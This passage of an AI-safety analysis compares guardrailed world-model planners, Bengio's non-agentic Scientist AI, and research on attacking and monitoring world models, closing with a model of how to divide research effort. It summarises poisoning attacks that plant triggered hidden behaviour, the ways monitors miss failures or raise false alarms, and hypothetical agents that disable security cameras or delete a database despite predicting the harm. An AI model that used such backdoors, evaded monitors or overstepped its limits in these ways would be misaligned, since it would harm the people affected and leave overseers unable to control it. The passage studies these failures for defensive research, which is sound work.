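A guardrail cost applies to the states that the planner predicts, which may differ from the states that actually occur. Suppose the child is hidden behind a chair and the world model predicts an empty floor. The direct route then has a guardrail cost of 0 and a total cost of 4, so the robot takes it and passes 0.4 metres from the child, even though the guardrail code worked as written.

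Searching for the lowest-cost plan makes the planner more likely to act on such errors. Suppose it considers 1,000 quick routes, all of them dangerous, and the world model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that any given route is safe. If someone picked a route at random, the guardrail would catch the danger 99% of the time. But the planner searches for a quick route with no guardrail cost, and about ten of the 1,000 will appear to have none. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous route looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The planner will prefer that route to any slower one that is actually safe.

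Frequent replanning helps when the mistake shows up in time to correct it. If each predicted step adds at most 2 centimetres of error, the error could reach the one-metre margin after 50 steps, whereas a robot that replans every five steps would be off by at most 10 centimetres. Replanning doesn't help once the robot has done something irreversible, such as pouring the soup on someone.

The abstract prediction LeCun prefers may also leave out details that matter for safety but hardly affect the next few predictions. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into images, the general layout of the scene was right but finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, were partly lost. A guardrail against pointing a knife at someone would need that angle. A larger model would probably keep it, but the programmers would have to check.

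### Costs that nobody knows how to write

Byrnes would object to the cost module even if the predictions were perfect. His main point is that nobody knows which reward function would make a powerful agent care about people, and an intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls LeCun's analysis of the module "cursory and flawed" and considers the proposal fundamentally doomed, but he credits LeCun with having a proposal, which he says most researchers in the area lack. He also wrote a separate essay on the problem in 2023.

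A cost term for coming within a metre of people is easy to write, but one for harming them is much harder. Programmers might try to penalise predicted signs of pain, but a planner could minimise those by keeping the household sedated. If they added a penalty for sedation, the search would move on to the next lowest-cost plan that they had not thought of. A better planner would find more such plans.

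The symbol grounding problem also returns, because the code has to detect harm in the encoder's output, which in LeWorldModel is 192 unlabelled numbers per image. To penalise deception, programmers would have to train a classifier to detect it in those numbers, so part of the cost function would be learned.

LeCun's design has an advantage here that Byrnes's criticism leaves out. A guardrail cost depends on what the planner predicts will happen. If the world model represents a future in which the owner believes something false, the guardrail can therefore penalise that future even if nobody would ever detect the lie. The recognition problem remains, but in that case the world model at least contains a representation of the false belief for a programmer to recognise.

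The best general defense of LeCun's planners is that their guardrails do not have to capture everything people want. His slides mention that a modern turbofan engine has more than 1,000 sensors. An engineer can easily write a limit on temperature or pressure, and can compare the planner's predictions with the sensor readings millions of times before anyone trusts the planner with a wider job. People could measure its errors, because they would be errors of prediction rather than hidden motives.

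That answer is convincing for an engine or a chemical plant, but it gets weaker as the job gets broader, because no sensor measures whether a negotiation was honest or whether a business plan left people worse off. AMI Labs hopes eventually to become "the main provider of intelligent systems", and if it succeeds, its systems will have to handle such jobs.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio wants to avoid writing cost functions at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger comes from combining high intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. They propose a *Scientist AI*, with one component that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could estimate how likely a drug is to work, or what a criminal will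 do next, without having any goals of its own.

The network inside could look much like a language model, but its training rewards different things. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main requirements.

One is *contextualisation*. If somebody writes on a forum that a certain drug cures migraines, a language model trained on the post learns to write similar sentences. A Scientist AI would record that a person made this claim at a certain time, and treat "the drug cures migraines" as a separate statement that may be true or false. If it initially gave the drug a 10% chance of working, and such a post were twice as likely to appear if the drug works than if it doesn't, the post would raise its estimate only to 18%. Similarly, it would treat a story about a robot that fears being switched off as evidence about writers,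 and would have no reason to adopt the fear.

The other requirement, *consequence invariance*, is that nothing a prediction causes may influence training. Suppose a system's election forecasts affect how people vote, and its developers reward it whenever a forecast proves right. It could learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore train only on a fixed dataset.

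This second requirement also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the system based on what happened after release. Companies routinely do this when they keep a version that customers like and drop one that customers complain about.

### Guarding other agents

LawZero's first use for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail on agents that other companies build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm, *p*, with and without the action. It blocks the action if taking it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by more than a threshold α. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 1.

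| Proposed action | Chance of harm if allowed | Chance of harm if blocked | Difference in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a company's old records | 2% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Block |
| Adjust a patient's insulin pump | 2% | 1.5% | 0.3 | Allow |
| Sell shares in a market that is already crashing | 50% | 40% | 0.4 | Allow |

The first two actions are equally risky in themselves, but leaving the insulin pump alone is also dangerous, so it makes sense to compare an action's risk with the risk of doing nothing. The rule has a weakness in the third case, where it would allow an action that adds ten percentage points of risk. The guardrail's operator would probably want a separate limit on the absolute increase.

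Probabilities would also help the robot account for the hidden child. If its world model gave a 20% chance that a child was behind the chair, the direct route would have an expected guardrail cost of 6 and a total cost of 10, so the robot would go around the table. In his April slides, LeCun recommends abandoning probabilistic models, though his design can represent more than one possible future.

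### What LawZero has shown by late 2026

The main result so far is a mathematical argument, the 2026 safety case, which tries to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals that would cause serious harm despite its guardrail. The reasoning is that such harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, that few possible predictors make such errors, and that nothing in the training favours the ones that do.

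Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular underestimates of risk, and each has a 10% chance of occurring by accident. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But if all 20 follow from a single misunderstanding that has a 1% chance, the chance of the disaster is 1%. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and makes further assumptions about how training behaves. Experiments are needed to test how closely real neural networks satisfy these assumptions, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes these experiments.

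Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their argument. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the best conclusion the data supports, so a perfectly honest guardrail could miss a hazard that nobody has recorded. There is also no finished algorithm for contextualisation. The paper specifies what such an algorithm would have to do, but applying it to trillions of words of text is a large task in itself.

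In January, Bengio told Fortune he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The safety case supports that confidence, but a working system would be much better evidence. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

### Why agents might win anyway

A customer who wants a flight booked or a program written will usually prefer a system that does the task over one that estimates the probability of success. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025. They expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous AI, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars.

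The guardrail is their way around this, since it can be useful in a world full of agents. But it has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, as Bengio acknowledges in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Somebody would have to train it at the same scale as the leading models and pay to run it alongside the agent. It must also make very few false alarms. If it wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions on a job has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. Developers under pressure would be tempted to raise α or buy something cheaper.

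Another objection is that a good predictor is most of an agent already. A short program could turn one into the other:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal.
3. Carry out the most promising action.
4. Tell the predictor what happened, and repeat.

This is close to LeCun's planner without the guardrail objectives. Bengio and colleagues concede that bad actors could do it, and they rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent it. Those measures would not stop a thief who had copied the weights, or a rival who had read the papers and trained their own predictor.

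An agent of this kind would still be better than some alternatives. Anyone could read its goal in the program, and its predictions would be honest, so investigators could ask why it chose an action. But the goal may still be a bad one. If disabling the security cameras would raise the chance of success, an honest predictor will report that, and the program will disable them. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions and acknowledges that its safety case does not cover them on its own.

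### Can safety research influence which successor wins?

LeCun's planners don't need safety researchers' help to succeed. AMI Labs is already well funded, and a Google Scholar search for JEPA returns more than 1,300 papers, according to LeCun's slides. If the approach works, companies will adopt it for its abilities. Safety researchers could have more influence on whether guardrail costs become a normal part of such planners, for instance by publishing good ones and testing them while the systems are small.

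The guardrails would be easy to remove later, because a developer who finds that they slow the robot down can delete their term from the cost function without harming the world model. LeCun also argues for open-source foundation models, and told an audience in June that blocking them in the name of safety ignores their role in spreading knowledge. If companies release planners openly, every user will be able to edit the cost function.

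Ordinary customers are not asking for an AI without goals, so Bengio depends much more on deliberate steering and is trying to attract money, people and political support. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is roughly a fifth of what AMI Labs raised in its first round. In an October article in Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies.

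The most relevant precedent is learning from human preferences, which spread because it made chatbots more useful. LawZero hopes its method will spread for a similar reason, and claims that it involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, the method may sacrifice autonomy for safety, and customers are paying for autonomy.

A Scientist AI could be worthwhile even if it doesn't replace agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if agents become the dominant kind of AI and 4% if Scientist AI does. Research that raises Scientist AI's chance of becoming dominant from 5% to 10% lowers the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points. If agents become dominant but half of them run behind a guardrail that cuts their share of the risk by a fifth, the risk falls by 1 percentage point. On these figures, LawZero is right to develop the guardrail first,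 though that conclusion would change if the guardrail missed most of the dangerous actions.

Steering also advances capabilities more than most safety research does, because it involves building the successor. A world model that predicts well for LeCun's planner would also work for a model-based reinforcement learner with a carelessly written reward function. A Scientist AI good enough to guard the strongest agents would be among the best predictors in the world, and some of its users would want it to do more than predict. LawZero can withhold the model's weights, but it has published much of the method so that governments and other laboratories will adopt it.

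## Attacks on and monitoring of today's world models

LeCun's and Bengio's guardrails both rely on a world model that predicts harm before it happens. Researchers can study how such predictions fail before anyone builds a powerful planner, because small world models already exist. They have begun to attack these models and to build monitors for them. Their results are a fair test of successor-specific research. If studying a design early is useful, this work should already have found some faults that people testing from outside would miss.

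### From a wrong prediction to an unsafe action

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, review the field, citing 163 works, and trace how an error in a world model becomes an unsafe act. They divide the route into six stages. Their own example is a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. With an invented pallet and invented speeds, it could go like this:

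1. Data and observations: the camera sees a pallet in a corridor, and then a shelf blocks the view.
2. State and memory: the robot's internal summary of the scene loses the pallet's position. This is the first error.
3. Dynamics and imagination: the world model predicts a clear corridor, which would be correct if there were no pallet.
4. Evaluation and planning: the direct route has the lowest cost, so the planner selects it.
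5. Action and control: the pallet comes back into view 0.8 metres ahead. At 2 metres a second, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 0.6 metres, and the robot cannot stop in the remaining 0.2.
6. Feedback and update: the log shows a prediction that did not come true. If engineers blame the dynamics and retrain them, the robot will go on forgetting pallets.

A world model can be very accurate on average and still cause this collision. Suppose it predicts whether each of 1,000 floor tiles will be free and gets 999 right. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but the robot still hits the pallet if the pallet is on the tile the model got wrong.

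Wang and colleagues therefore propose counting *decision-critical errors*, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed, which plan ranks as safest or which action the robot takes. Giving every wall the wrong colour would not count. To find these errors, testers would run the same candidate plans through the world model and a trusted reference, and check whether the decisions differ. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the planner and the task as well as the model, so a world model that is safe in one robot may be unsafe in another.

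In experiments too, a world model can predict accurately but lead to poor control. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged a world model for a simple simulated balancing task. The controller did much worse, but the model's prediction score on held-out data did not fall, so a developer who checked only that score would have approved the damaged model. Because the researchers could edit the model directly, this doesn't show that an outsider could do the same.

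### What attackers have achieved so far

Several attacks in the survey corrupt what a world model learns from. In one, tampered training data led a driving model to leave a visible rider out of its forecasts. A driving system trained on top of that model then planned routes that did not avoid the rider. The researchers measured only the planned routes, so no real or simulated vehicle hit anyone.

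Another attack corrupted the inputs to a world model, but not its weights, while a separate agent was training inside it. The agent learned a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger set off, and kept that behaviour when moved to the original simulator. Checking the world model's weights for tampering would not have revealed the attack.

A third result involves systems that output predicted futures and actions together from one network. Researchers changed the actions while leaving the predicted futures almost the same, and the simulated robots failed their tasks. A supervisor watching the predictions as video would have had little reason to intervene. LeCun's planners should be less exposed to this attack because they choose actions by searching through the predictions, but companies may build other designs.

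Wang and colleagues distinguish direct tests of a learned world model from tests of a neighbouring component, tests of a whole system that do not isolate the world model's part, and general background. A test of a neighbouring component may give stronger evidence of how a robot behaves than a direct test does, so the categories do not rank quality. The survey classifies each result separately, so one paper can be direct evidence for one claim and background for another, and the 163 works cannot be divided into direct and indirect totals. The three attacks above are direct evidence, but none was tested beyond planned routes or simulation. Advice on protecting a world model's memory from tampering is mostly inferred from other kinds of software, because few people have studied the problem in world models. None of the tests and benchmarks that the survey examines follows an error from the model's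 internal state through physical harm to recovery and a later update.

### World models that check an agent's commands

Some researchers have proposed using world models as a safety check for today's language-model agents. Before an agent runs a command on a real computer, the world model predicts what the command will do, and the agent goes ahead only if the predicted result looks harmless. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions of two models are good enough for this: Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model (32 billion). Both are themselves language models, trained to predict a computer's text output. The team tested them on their own, not as part of a complete agent, and knew of no public agent that relies on a world model.

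They used a free language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They ran each script in a sandbox for up to 30 seconds and compared the result with the predictions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the printed output and for the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed.

| Difficulty | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | Meta: exit code | Meta: output |
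|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
| Instructions planted in the script | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
| Heavy computation | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Random or unordered results | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Differences between software versions | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Facts about the network or surroundings | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| Very long output | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
| All scripts | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

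Qwen's model predicted 91% of exit codes correctly, only slightly better than the 87% a program would have scored by always predicting success, since 612 of the 700 scripts ended normally. Meta's model scored below 87%. The other 88 scripts failed or ran out of time or memory, which are the cases a safety check is meant to catch. Qwen's model got the exit code wrong for about 47 of these and Meta's for about 86. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both models are biased towards predicting success.

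The models were worse at predicting running times. In a test with a limit of one hour, both models predicted too short a time in 95% of cases. Meta's model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, although about a fifth of them had not finished after an hour. An agent that relied on these predictions could approve a command that ties up its machine indefinitely. Better training would help only up to a point, because no program can work out in advance, for every other program, whether it will finish.

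The lowest scores may understate the models' ability. Qwen's 5% comes from scripts that depend on facts it could not know, such as the state of a network connection, and a wrong guess about the time of day counts as a failure even if it could never hurt anyone. Meta's model has no official instructions for this task, so it had to use those written for Qwen's, which may have lowered its scores.

Qwen's model did better against instructions planted in a script, which it almost always ignored, although similar tricks work on many language models. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that being trained to simulate programs rather than obey instructions may have made it more resistant. If so, forecasts based on ordinary language models would have been too pessimistic about planted instructions and too optimistic about running times.

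The check can also create a new risk. A world model keeps a record of everything the agent has done so that it can predict what comes next. A password deleted from the real computer may remain in that record, and an attacker might be able to recover it.

Most of the remedies do not depend on how the world model works. Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating the world model as untrusted, like the agent itself, and limiting the time, memory and text each can use. They also suggest generating several predictions of the same command's outcome, since disagreement among them is a sign of uncertainty.

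### A monitor that looks inside a JEPA planner

*Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) describes a monitor for LeWorldModel, the JEPA planner with 15 million parameters. The monitor is designed to use the network's internal sensitivities to detect when a plan is going to fail.

A *Jacobian* is a table that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose part of a network has two inputs and computes *y*₁ = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂. At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, its Jacobian is:

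| | Small change in *x*₁ | Small change in *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on *y*₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on *y*₂ | 1 | 3 |

Adding up the effects of each input gives the list (3, 4), which Walker and colleagues call a *centroid*. The centroid describes how this part of the network responds to its inputs, whereas the activations are its outputs. At a different point, such as *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 1, the centroid is (3, 6) because the network responds differently there.

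After each move, the monitor computes the predictor's centroid for the state that the world model had predicted and for the state that occurred. It compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. A second version describes the current state and the goal in terms of 64 common patterns, then compares them. The team ran the same comparisons on activations to test whether the Jacobians add anything. They also tried two simpler signals, the unfamiliarity of the activations and the planner's predicted distance from the goal at the end of its plan.

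They tested all of these on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and moving between two rooms. The planner succeeded in 88% and 84% of attempts, respectively, when goals were 25 steps away, but only 19% and 35% when they were 75 steps away. The table gives the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failed attempt as more worrying than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

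| Signal | Block, 25 steps | Rooms, 25 steps | Block, 75 steps | Rooms, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids, predicted against actual state | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Activations, predicted against actual state | 0.876 | 0.756 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| Centroids, current state against goal | 0.656 | 0.863 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Activations, current state against goal | 0.646 | 0.871 | 0.958 | 0.946 |
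| Planner's expected distance from the goal | 0.782 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Unfamiliar activations | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.776 |

Centroids are clearly better than activations when the monitor compares predicted with actual states in the two-room task. In most other comparisons the difference is very small, for example 0.960 against 0.958 for pushing the block to a distant goal. The planner's expected distance from the goal, which it has to calculate anyway, does nearly as well on the harder tasks.

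Walker and colleagues' more useful result is a check that works before the robot moves. They found that the encoder sometimes represents the goal correctly while the predictor hardly responds to it, and plans made when this happens almost always fail. They set the check's alarm threshold using only ordinary attempts, with no examples of failure, and it gave false alarms on at most 1% of those attempts. On the block task with distant goals, the check flagged 72 of 250 plans, and all 72 failed when the planner carried them out.

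Giving the flagged attempts a nearer goal raised the overall success rate from 18.8% to 26.4%. Part of that gain came from making the task easier, since giving nearer goals to the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised the rate to 22.8%. In the two-room task, the check raised success from 34.8% to 48.0%, compared with 38.4% for random choice. Failure in these experiments means that the planner did not reach its goal, and nothing in either task could come to harm.

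### How prediction error limits planning error

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, approach the same planners mathematically. They prove that a planner with a good enough world model cannot do much worse than the best possible one:

planning regret ≤ 2*Tc*√*R*.

Planning regret is the best achievable chance of reaching the goal minus the chance with the planner's chosen actions, averaged over starting points and goals. *T* is the number of steps in the plan. *R* measures how badly the model predicts the next abstract representation for the action it predicts worst. The constant *c* depends on how common different situations are and grows when some starting situations are rare.

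If *c* is 1 and *R* is 0.0001, a 10-step plan has a regret of at most 0.2, so the planner's chance of success is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible. For a 50-step plan the limit is 1, which provides no guarantee. To restore the original guarantee, developers would have to make *R* 25 times smaller. If one starting situation is 10,000 times rarer than one of the goals, *c* is at least 100, and *R* has to be at least 10,000 times smaller to give the same guarantee as when *c* is 1. The worst case determines *c*, so a single rare situation weakens the guarantee for every task.

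The proof also relies on assumptions that would not hold for a household robot. For plans of more than one step, the same action in the same situation must always have the same result. Cui and colleagues consider this true of real physical systems, but if a child is hiding behind a chair, the same camera image and action can lead to different results. Every action must also be equally likely, averaged over the goals, to lead to a goal. Finally, the theorem applies to a modified training objective, which Cui and colleagues chose because it is easier to analyse.

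The experiments fit the general pattern. DINO-WM, another planner that predicts representations, got the block into place in 64.0% of attempts at a horizon of 25 steps, 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. Combining representations from two depths of the network raised the success rate at 75 steps to 14.0%.

The main limitation for safety is that regret measures only whether the planner reaches its goal. A robot that scalds someone on the way to the table but still delivers the soup has zero regret. A similar guarantee for a guardrail would require a bound on errors in the predicted guardrail cost, including in the rare situations where this bound is weakest.

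### Which findings needed more than outside testing

Imgrund and colleagues needed only black-box testing to find everything they measured. However, they chose which scripts to try by considering what information is unavailable to a model that predicts computer output. Tests of ordinary scripts would mostly have recorded successes, much as tests on ordinary CoinRun levels did.

Any tester would also have noticed, without looking inside LeWorldModel, that it fails much more often when goals are far away. Inspecting its internals added a warning of failure before the first move and an explanation of some of the failures. Both required access to the planner, but a developer could give outside testers much of the warning by publishing the planner's expected distance from the goal as an extra output.

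Comparing a world model's predictions with what actually happens is a similar compromise. In an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, researchers detected unexpected forces on a small drone by comparing a world model's predictions with the drone's actual motion. This method requires a planner whose predictions people can check, but they do not have to understand its network. The comparison does not identify the cause of a mismatch, and an alarm may come too late for the drone to recover.

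Wang and colleagues identify a problem with how safety controls interact with learning, and it is the one that outside tests would be least likely to reveal. Suppose a robot decides to drive at a pallet and an external safety system brakes instead. If the log pairs the robot's decision with what happened next, a world model trained on it will learn that driving at a pallet causes no collision. That lesson is false and dangerous, and the model will learn it faster the more often the safety system works. The robot would still look safe in every test with the safety system on.

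This is still an inference, because the closest experiment was on a learned policy, not a world model. The remedy, which is easy to apply early, is to record both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out. This matters most for agents that keep learning after release, so it is a good example of what thinking about a particular design can add to black-box control.

### From small robotics models to a general planner

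The results that follow from logic should hold for models of any size. A planner a million times larger than LeWorldModel still could not see objects hidden behind a shelf or predict the running time of every program. The two text models are more than 2,000 times larger than LeWorldModel and still make serious errors, but they are weak evidence of how a larger JEPA planner would behave.

The monitor's settings are much less likely to carry over. The best place to monitor the predictor was near its input for the block task and at its deepest layer for the two-room task, and the alarm thresholds also differed. Somebody can look up the right settings for two known tasks, but a general planner would constantly face tasks for which nobody had calibrated the monitor. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether their method works on other world models.

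The alarms would also be less useful if failures were rarer. LeWorldModel failed in four out of five attempts to push the block to a distant goal, so most alarms there could easily be correct. Suppose a general planner fails once in 1,000 plans, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good plans. The monitor would raise about 55 false alarms for every correct one, and staff would soon be tempted to switch it off.

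A more basic difficulty is that the monitor detects only plans that will not work. The researchers supplied the right goal as an image in these experiments, so the planner could fail only through incompetence. A powerful planner with a badly written cost function might represent its goal perfectly, predict the results accurately and carry out a harmful plan. The monitor would probably pass that plan because there would be no mismatch between encoder and predictor.

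Researchers could begin testing now whether the monitor works on larger models. They could choose its layer and threshold on small JEPA models, then check whether it still predicts failure with the same settings on larger ones, such as the robot version of V-JEPA 2. They could also give some of the planners a deliberately faulty cost function and count how often the monitor detects the fault.

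## Comparing the cases and dividing effort between the two hedges

A team that divides its effort between the two hedges needs to know what each method would require once a successor appeared. The table compares the seven cases on that basis.

| Case | What researchers must know about the successor | What else has to be true | Warning time it needs | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What it senses and does, and what its training situations had in common | Tests resemble real use, and the system neither recognises them nor changes much afterwards | Months to rebuild the tests, and longer for systems that work unattended for months | The same wrong goal turned up in two different game-playing networks |
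| Recovering beliefs from choices | Almost nothing about its design | The agent is competent, accepts the testers' goals and answers honestly | Little for a few important questions, far too much for a whole household | A proof, and experiments in small simulated environments |
| Containment and security | Which connections it needs to do its job | Staff act on alerts, and few enough people own such systems to protect them all | Little, if good sandboxes already exist | Real breakouts, all by language models |
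| Repeating language-model research | How to train it and read its internal numbers | It is not yet far beyond human ability, and its developers give researchers access | Five to 40 weeks in the example of 200 experiments | Several tools worked on Mamba, which is also a language model |
| Reward functions for brain-like AGI | Its learning algorithm and how rewards enter it | Byrnes's theory of social instincts is right in enough detail to copy | Years of work before the system exists | Some neuroscience for the general picture, and no working reward function |
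| Planners and predictors meant to be safe by design | Nearly everything, since researchers choose the design | The predictions are right, the costs capture real harm, and customers accept the product | Years, because the design has to win customers before a more dangerous one does | A small planner without guardrails, and a mathematical argument about a predictor |
| Attacks on and monitors for world models | What its world model predicts, and sometimes its internals | Faults in small models persist in large ones | Little for faults that follow from logic, more to recalibrate monitors | Simulations, and 700 test scripts |

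### Where the cases agree and differ

Every method in the table needs some knowledge of the successor. Even the black-box tests of CoinRun agents and text-based world models depended on knowing something about those systems, because nobody can try every test and knowing how a system learned helps testers choose which ones to run. A team that works only on architecture-agnostic methods will therefore still need a few people who understand the successor when it arrives.

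The methods differ more in what they do about a fault. Containment limits the damage whatever the cause. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats monitoring and access control as defences that can reduce harm even if the developers have failed to align the model. Behavioural tests can find a fault but don't fix it. Except for learning from human preferences, the methods that try to give a successor better goals are specific to one design and have the weakest evidence. Better firewalls can give researchers more time for that work but cannot replace it if agents keep getting better at finding gaps in them.

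Guardrails that rely on a world model can also fail when the model's prediction is correct. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) separates three requirements: the prediction has to capture the danger, the agent has to use the prediction when deciding, and the agent has to turn it into a safe action. Most research on world models concerns the accuracy of the prediction, but greater accuracy would not fix an agent that correctly predicts an action will delete a database and takes that action anyway.

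The field has not spread its effort evenly over these possibilities. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined which kinds of AI were covered in research papers and media documents. They found that safety research concentrated heavily on certain paradigms and did not anticipate future systems well enough. They wanted researchers to state which kinds of AI each safety problem applies to. Their data predate ChatGPT, but Byrnes's guess that more than 95% of the field is counting on language models suggests that the imbalance persists.

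### When research on one successor is the better bet

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an hour of architecture-agnostic work is worth *a*. An hour of research on one particular successor is worth *t* if that successor arrives. If it doesn't, the hour is worth only a fraction *c* of *t*, because some findings apply to other kinds of AI. Let *p* be the probability that this successor arrives before language models themselves become dangerous. The expected value of an hour of specific research is then

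*pt* + (1 − *p*)*ct*.

This is greater than *a* when

*p* > (*a*/*t* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Nobody has measured *a*, *t* or *c*, so the figures here are only illustrations. With *a* = 1, *t* = 4 and *c* = 0.05, research on the successor is four times as valuable as agnostic work if the successor arrives, and a fifth as valuable if it doesn't. The threshold is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 21%.

| Situation | *a* | *t* | *c* | Threshold for *p* |
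|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 21% |
| A sharp arrival leaves no time to test | 0.6 | 4 | 0.05 | 11% |
| The research also speeds up the successor | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Both of these | 0.6 | 3 | 0.05 | 16% |
| More of the findings carry over | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 6% |

The 11% figure is probably too low for most teams. It comes from assuming that agnostic work loses value in every future, but better sandboxes would still help with language models if no successor arrived. If agnostic work keeps its full value in that case and is worth nothing if the successor does arrive, the threshold is 17%. A fall in value to 0.6 in every future makes more sense for someone like Byrnes, who doesn't expect language models to become the main danger.

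The 21% threshold applies to the probability of a single successor, which makes it harder to reach than it looks. One commenter on Byrnes's essay put the combined probability of all routes to AGI other than language models at about a third. Dividing that equally among model-based learners, world-model planners and brain-like AGI gives each about 11%, which is below the threshold even though the combined probability is well above it.

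The last row of the table may be the most useful in practice, because a team has little influence on *p* but can choose projects with a high *c*. For example, Byrnes's argument about undetected lies has a higher *c* than a detailed theory of the hypothalamus. With these figures, once *c* reaches 0.25, research on the successor is worth as much as agnostic work even if the successor never comes.

### Why a successor below the threshold still deserves effort

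The calculation so far assumes that the thousandth hour of work on a problem is as valuable as the first. On that assumption, a team should put all its effort into whichever hedge is more valuable, so at *p* = 15% it would do no research on the successor.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that when a problem's difficulty is so uncertain that it could take ten person-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort *x*, so returns diminish, with the value of one more hour proportional to 1/*x*.

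At *p* = 15%, an hour of specific research has a starting value of *s* = 4 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 0.77, compared with 1 for agnostic work. If *x* is now the share of effort that goes to the successor, the total value is

*a* ln(1 − *x*) + *s* ln(*x*).

The best division is the one at which moving an hour in either direction gains nothing, so *s*/*x* = *a*/(1 − *x*). This gives

*x* = *s*/(*a* + *s*) = 0.77/1.77, or about 44%.

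Research on the successor gets almost half the effort even though the successor's probability is below the 21% threshold. With diminishing returns, the two hedges should get equal effort at the threshold. Below it, architecture-agnostic work should get more than half but not all, because long before it takes up all the effort, another hour of it is worth less than the first hours on a neglected successor.

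The exact figure is not very reliable. A logarithm makes the first few minutes of work on anything almost infinitely valuable, so the same formula gives a successor 17% of all effort even if it has no chance of arriving. One correction is to replace ln(*n*) with ln(1 + *n*/50), where *n* is the number of researchers on a problem, so that returns diminish slowly until about 50 people are working on it. With this change, 37 people in a field of 100 should study the successor when *p* is 15%, and none should when *p* is below about 3.5%.

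These shares describe a whole field, and a single team should not copy them. Suppose 97 of the 100 researchers already work on agnostic methods and three on the successor. The next researcher would do about twice as much good by joining the three as by joining the 97 under the corrected formula, and about 25 times as much under the plain logarithm. Both formulas favour the neglected problem, so a small team should probably work only on the successor and leave sandboxes to others.

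Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, recommends more caution. He expects attempts at alignment to end in either near-total success or catastrophe, and concludes that it is better to ignore a research programme that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails. This rule favours methods that make few assumptions. It is good for deciding which methods to trust with a dangerous system but less useful for deciding what to study, because a failed theory of compassion takes up several years of some researchers' time and leads to catastrophe only if somebody builds an AGI that depends on it.

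### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out safety research on language models, which occupies most of the field. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, although a neuroscientist who studies the hypothalamus would need time to retrain as a security engineer. Both simplifications make large, sudden changes in the division of effort look easier than they are.

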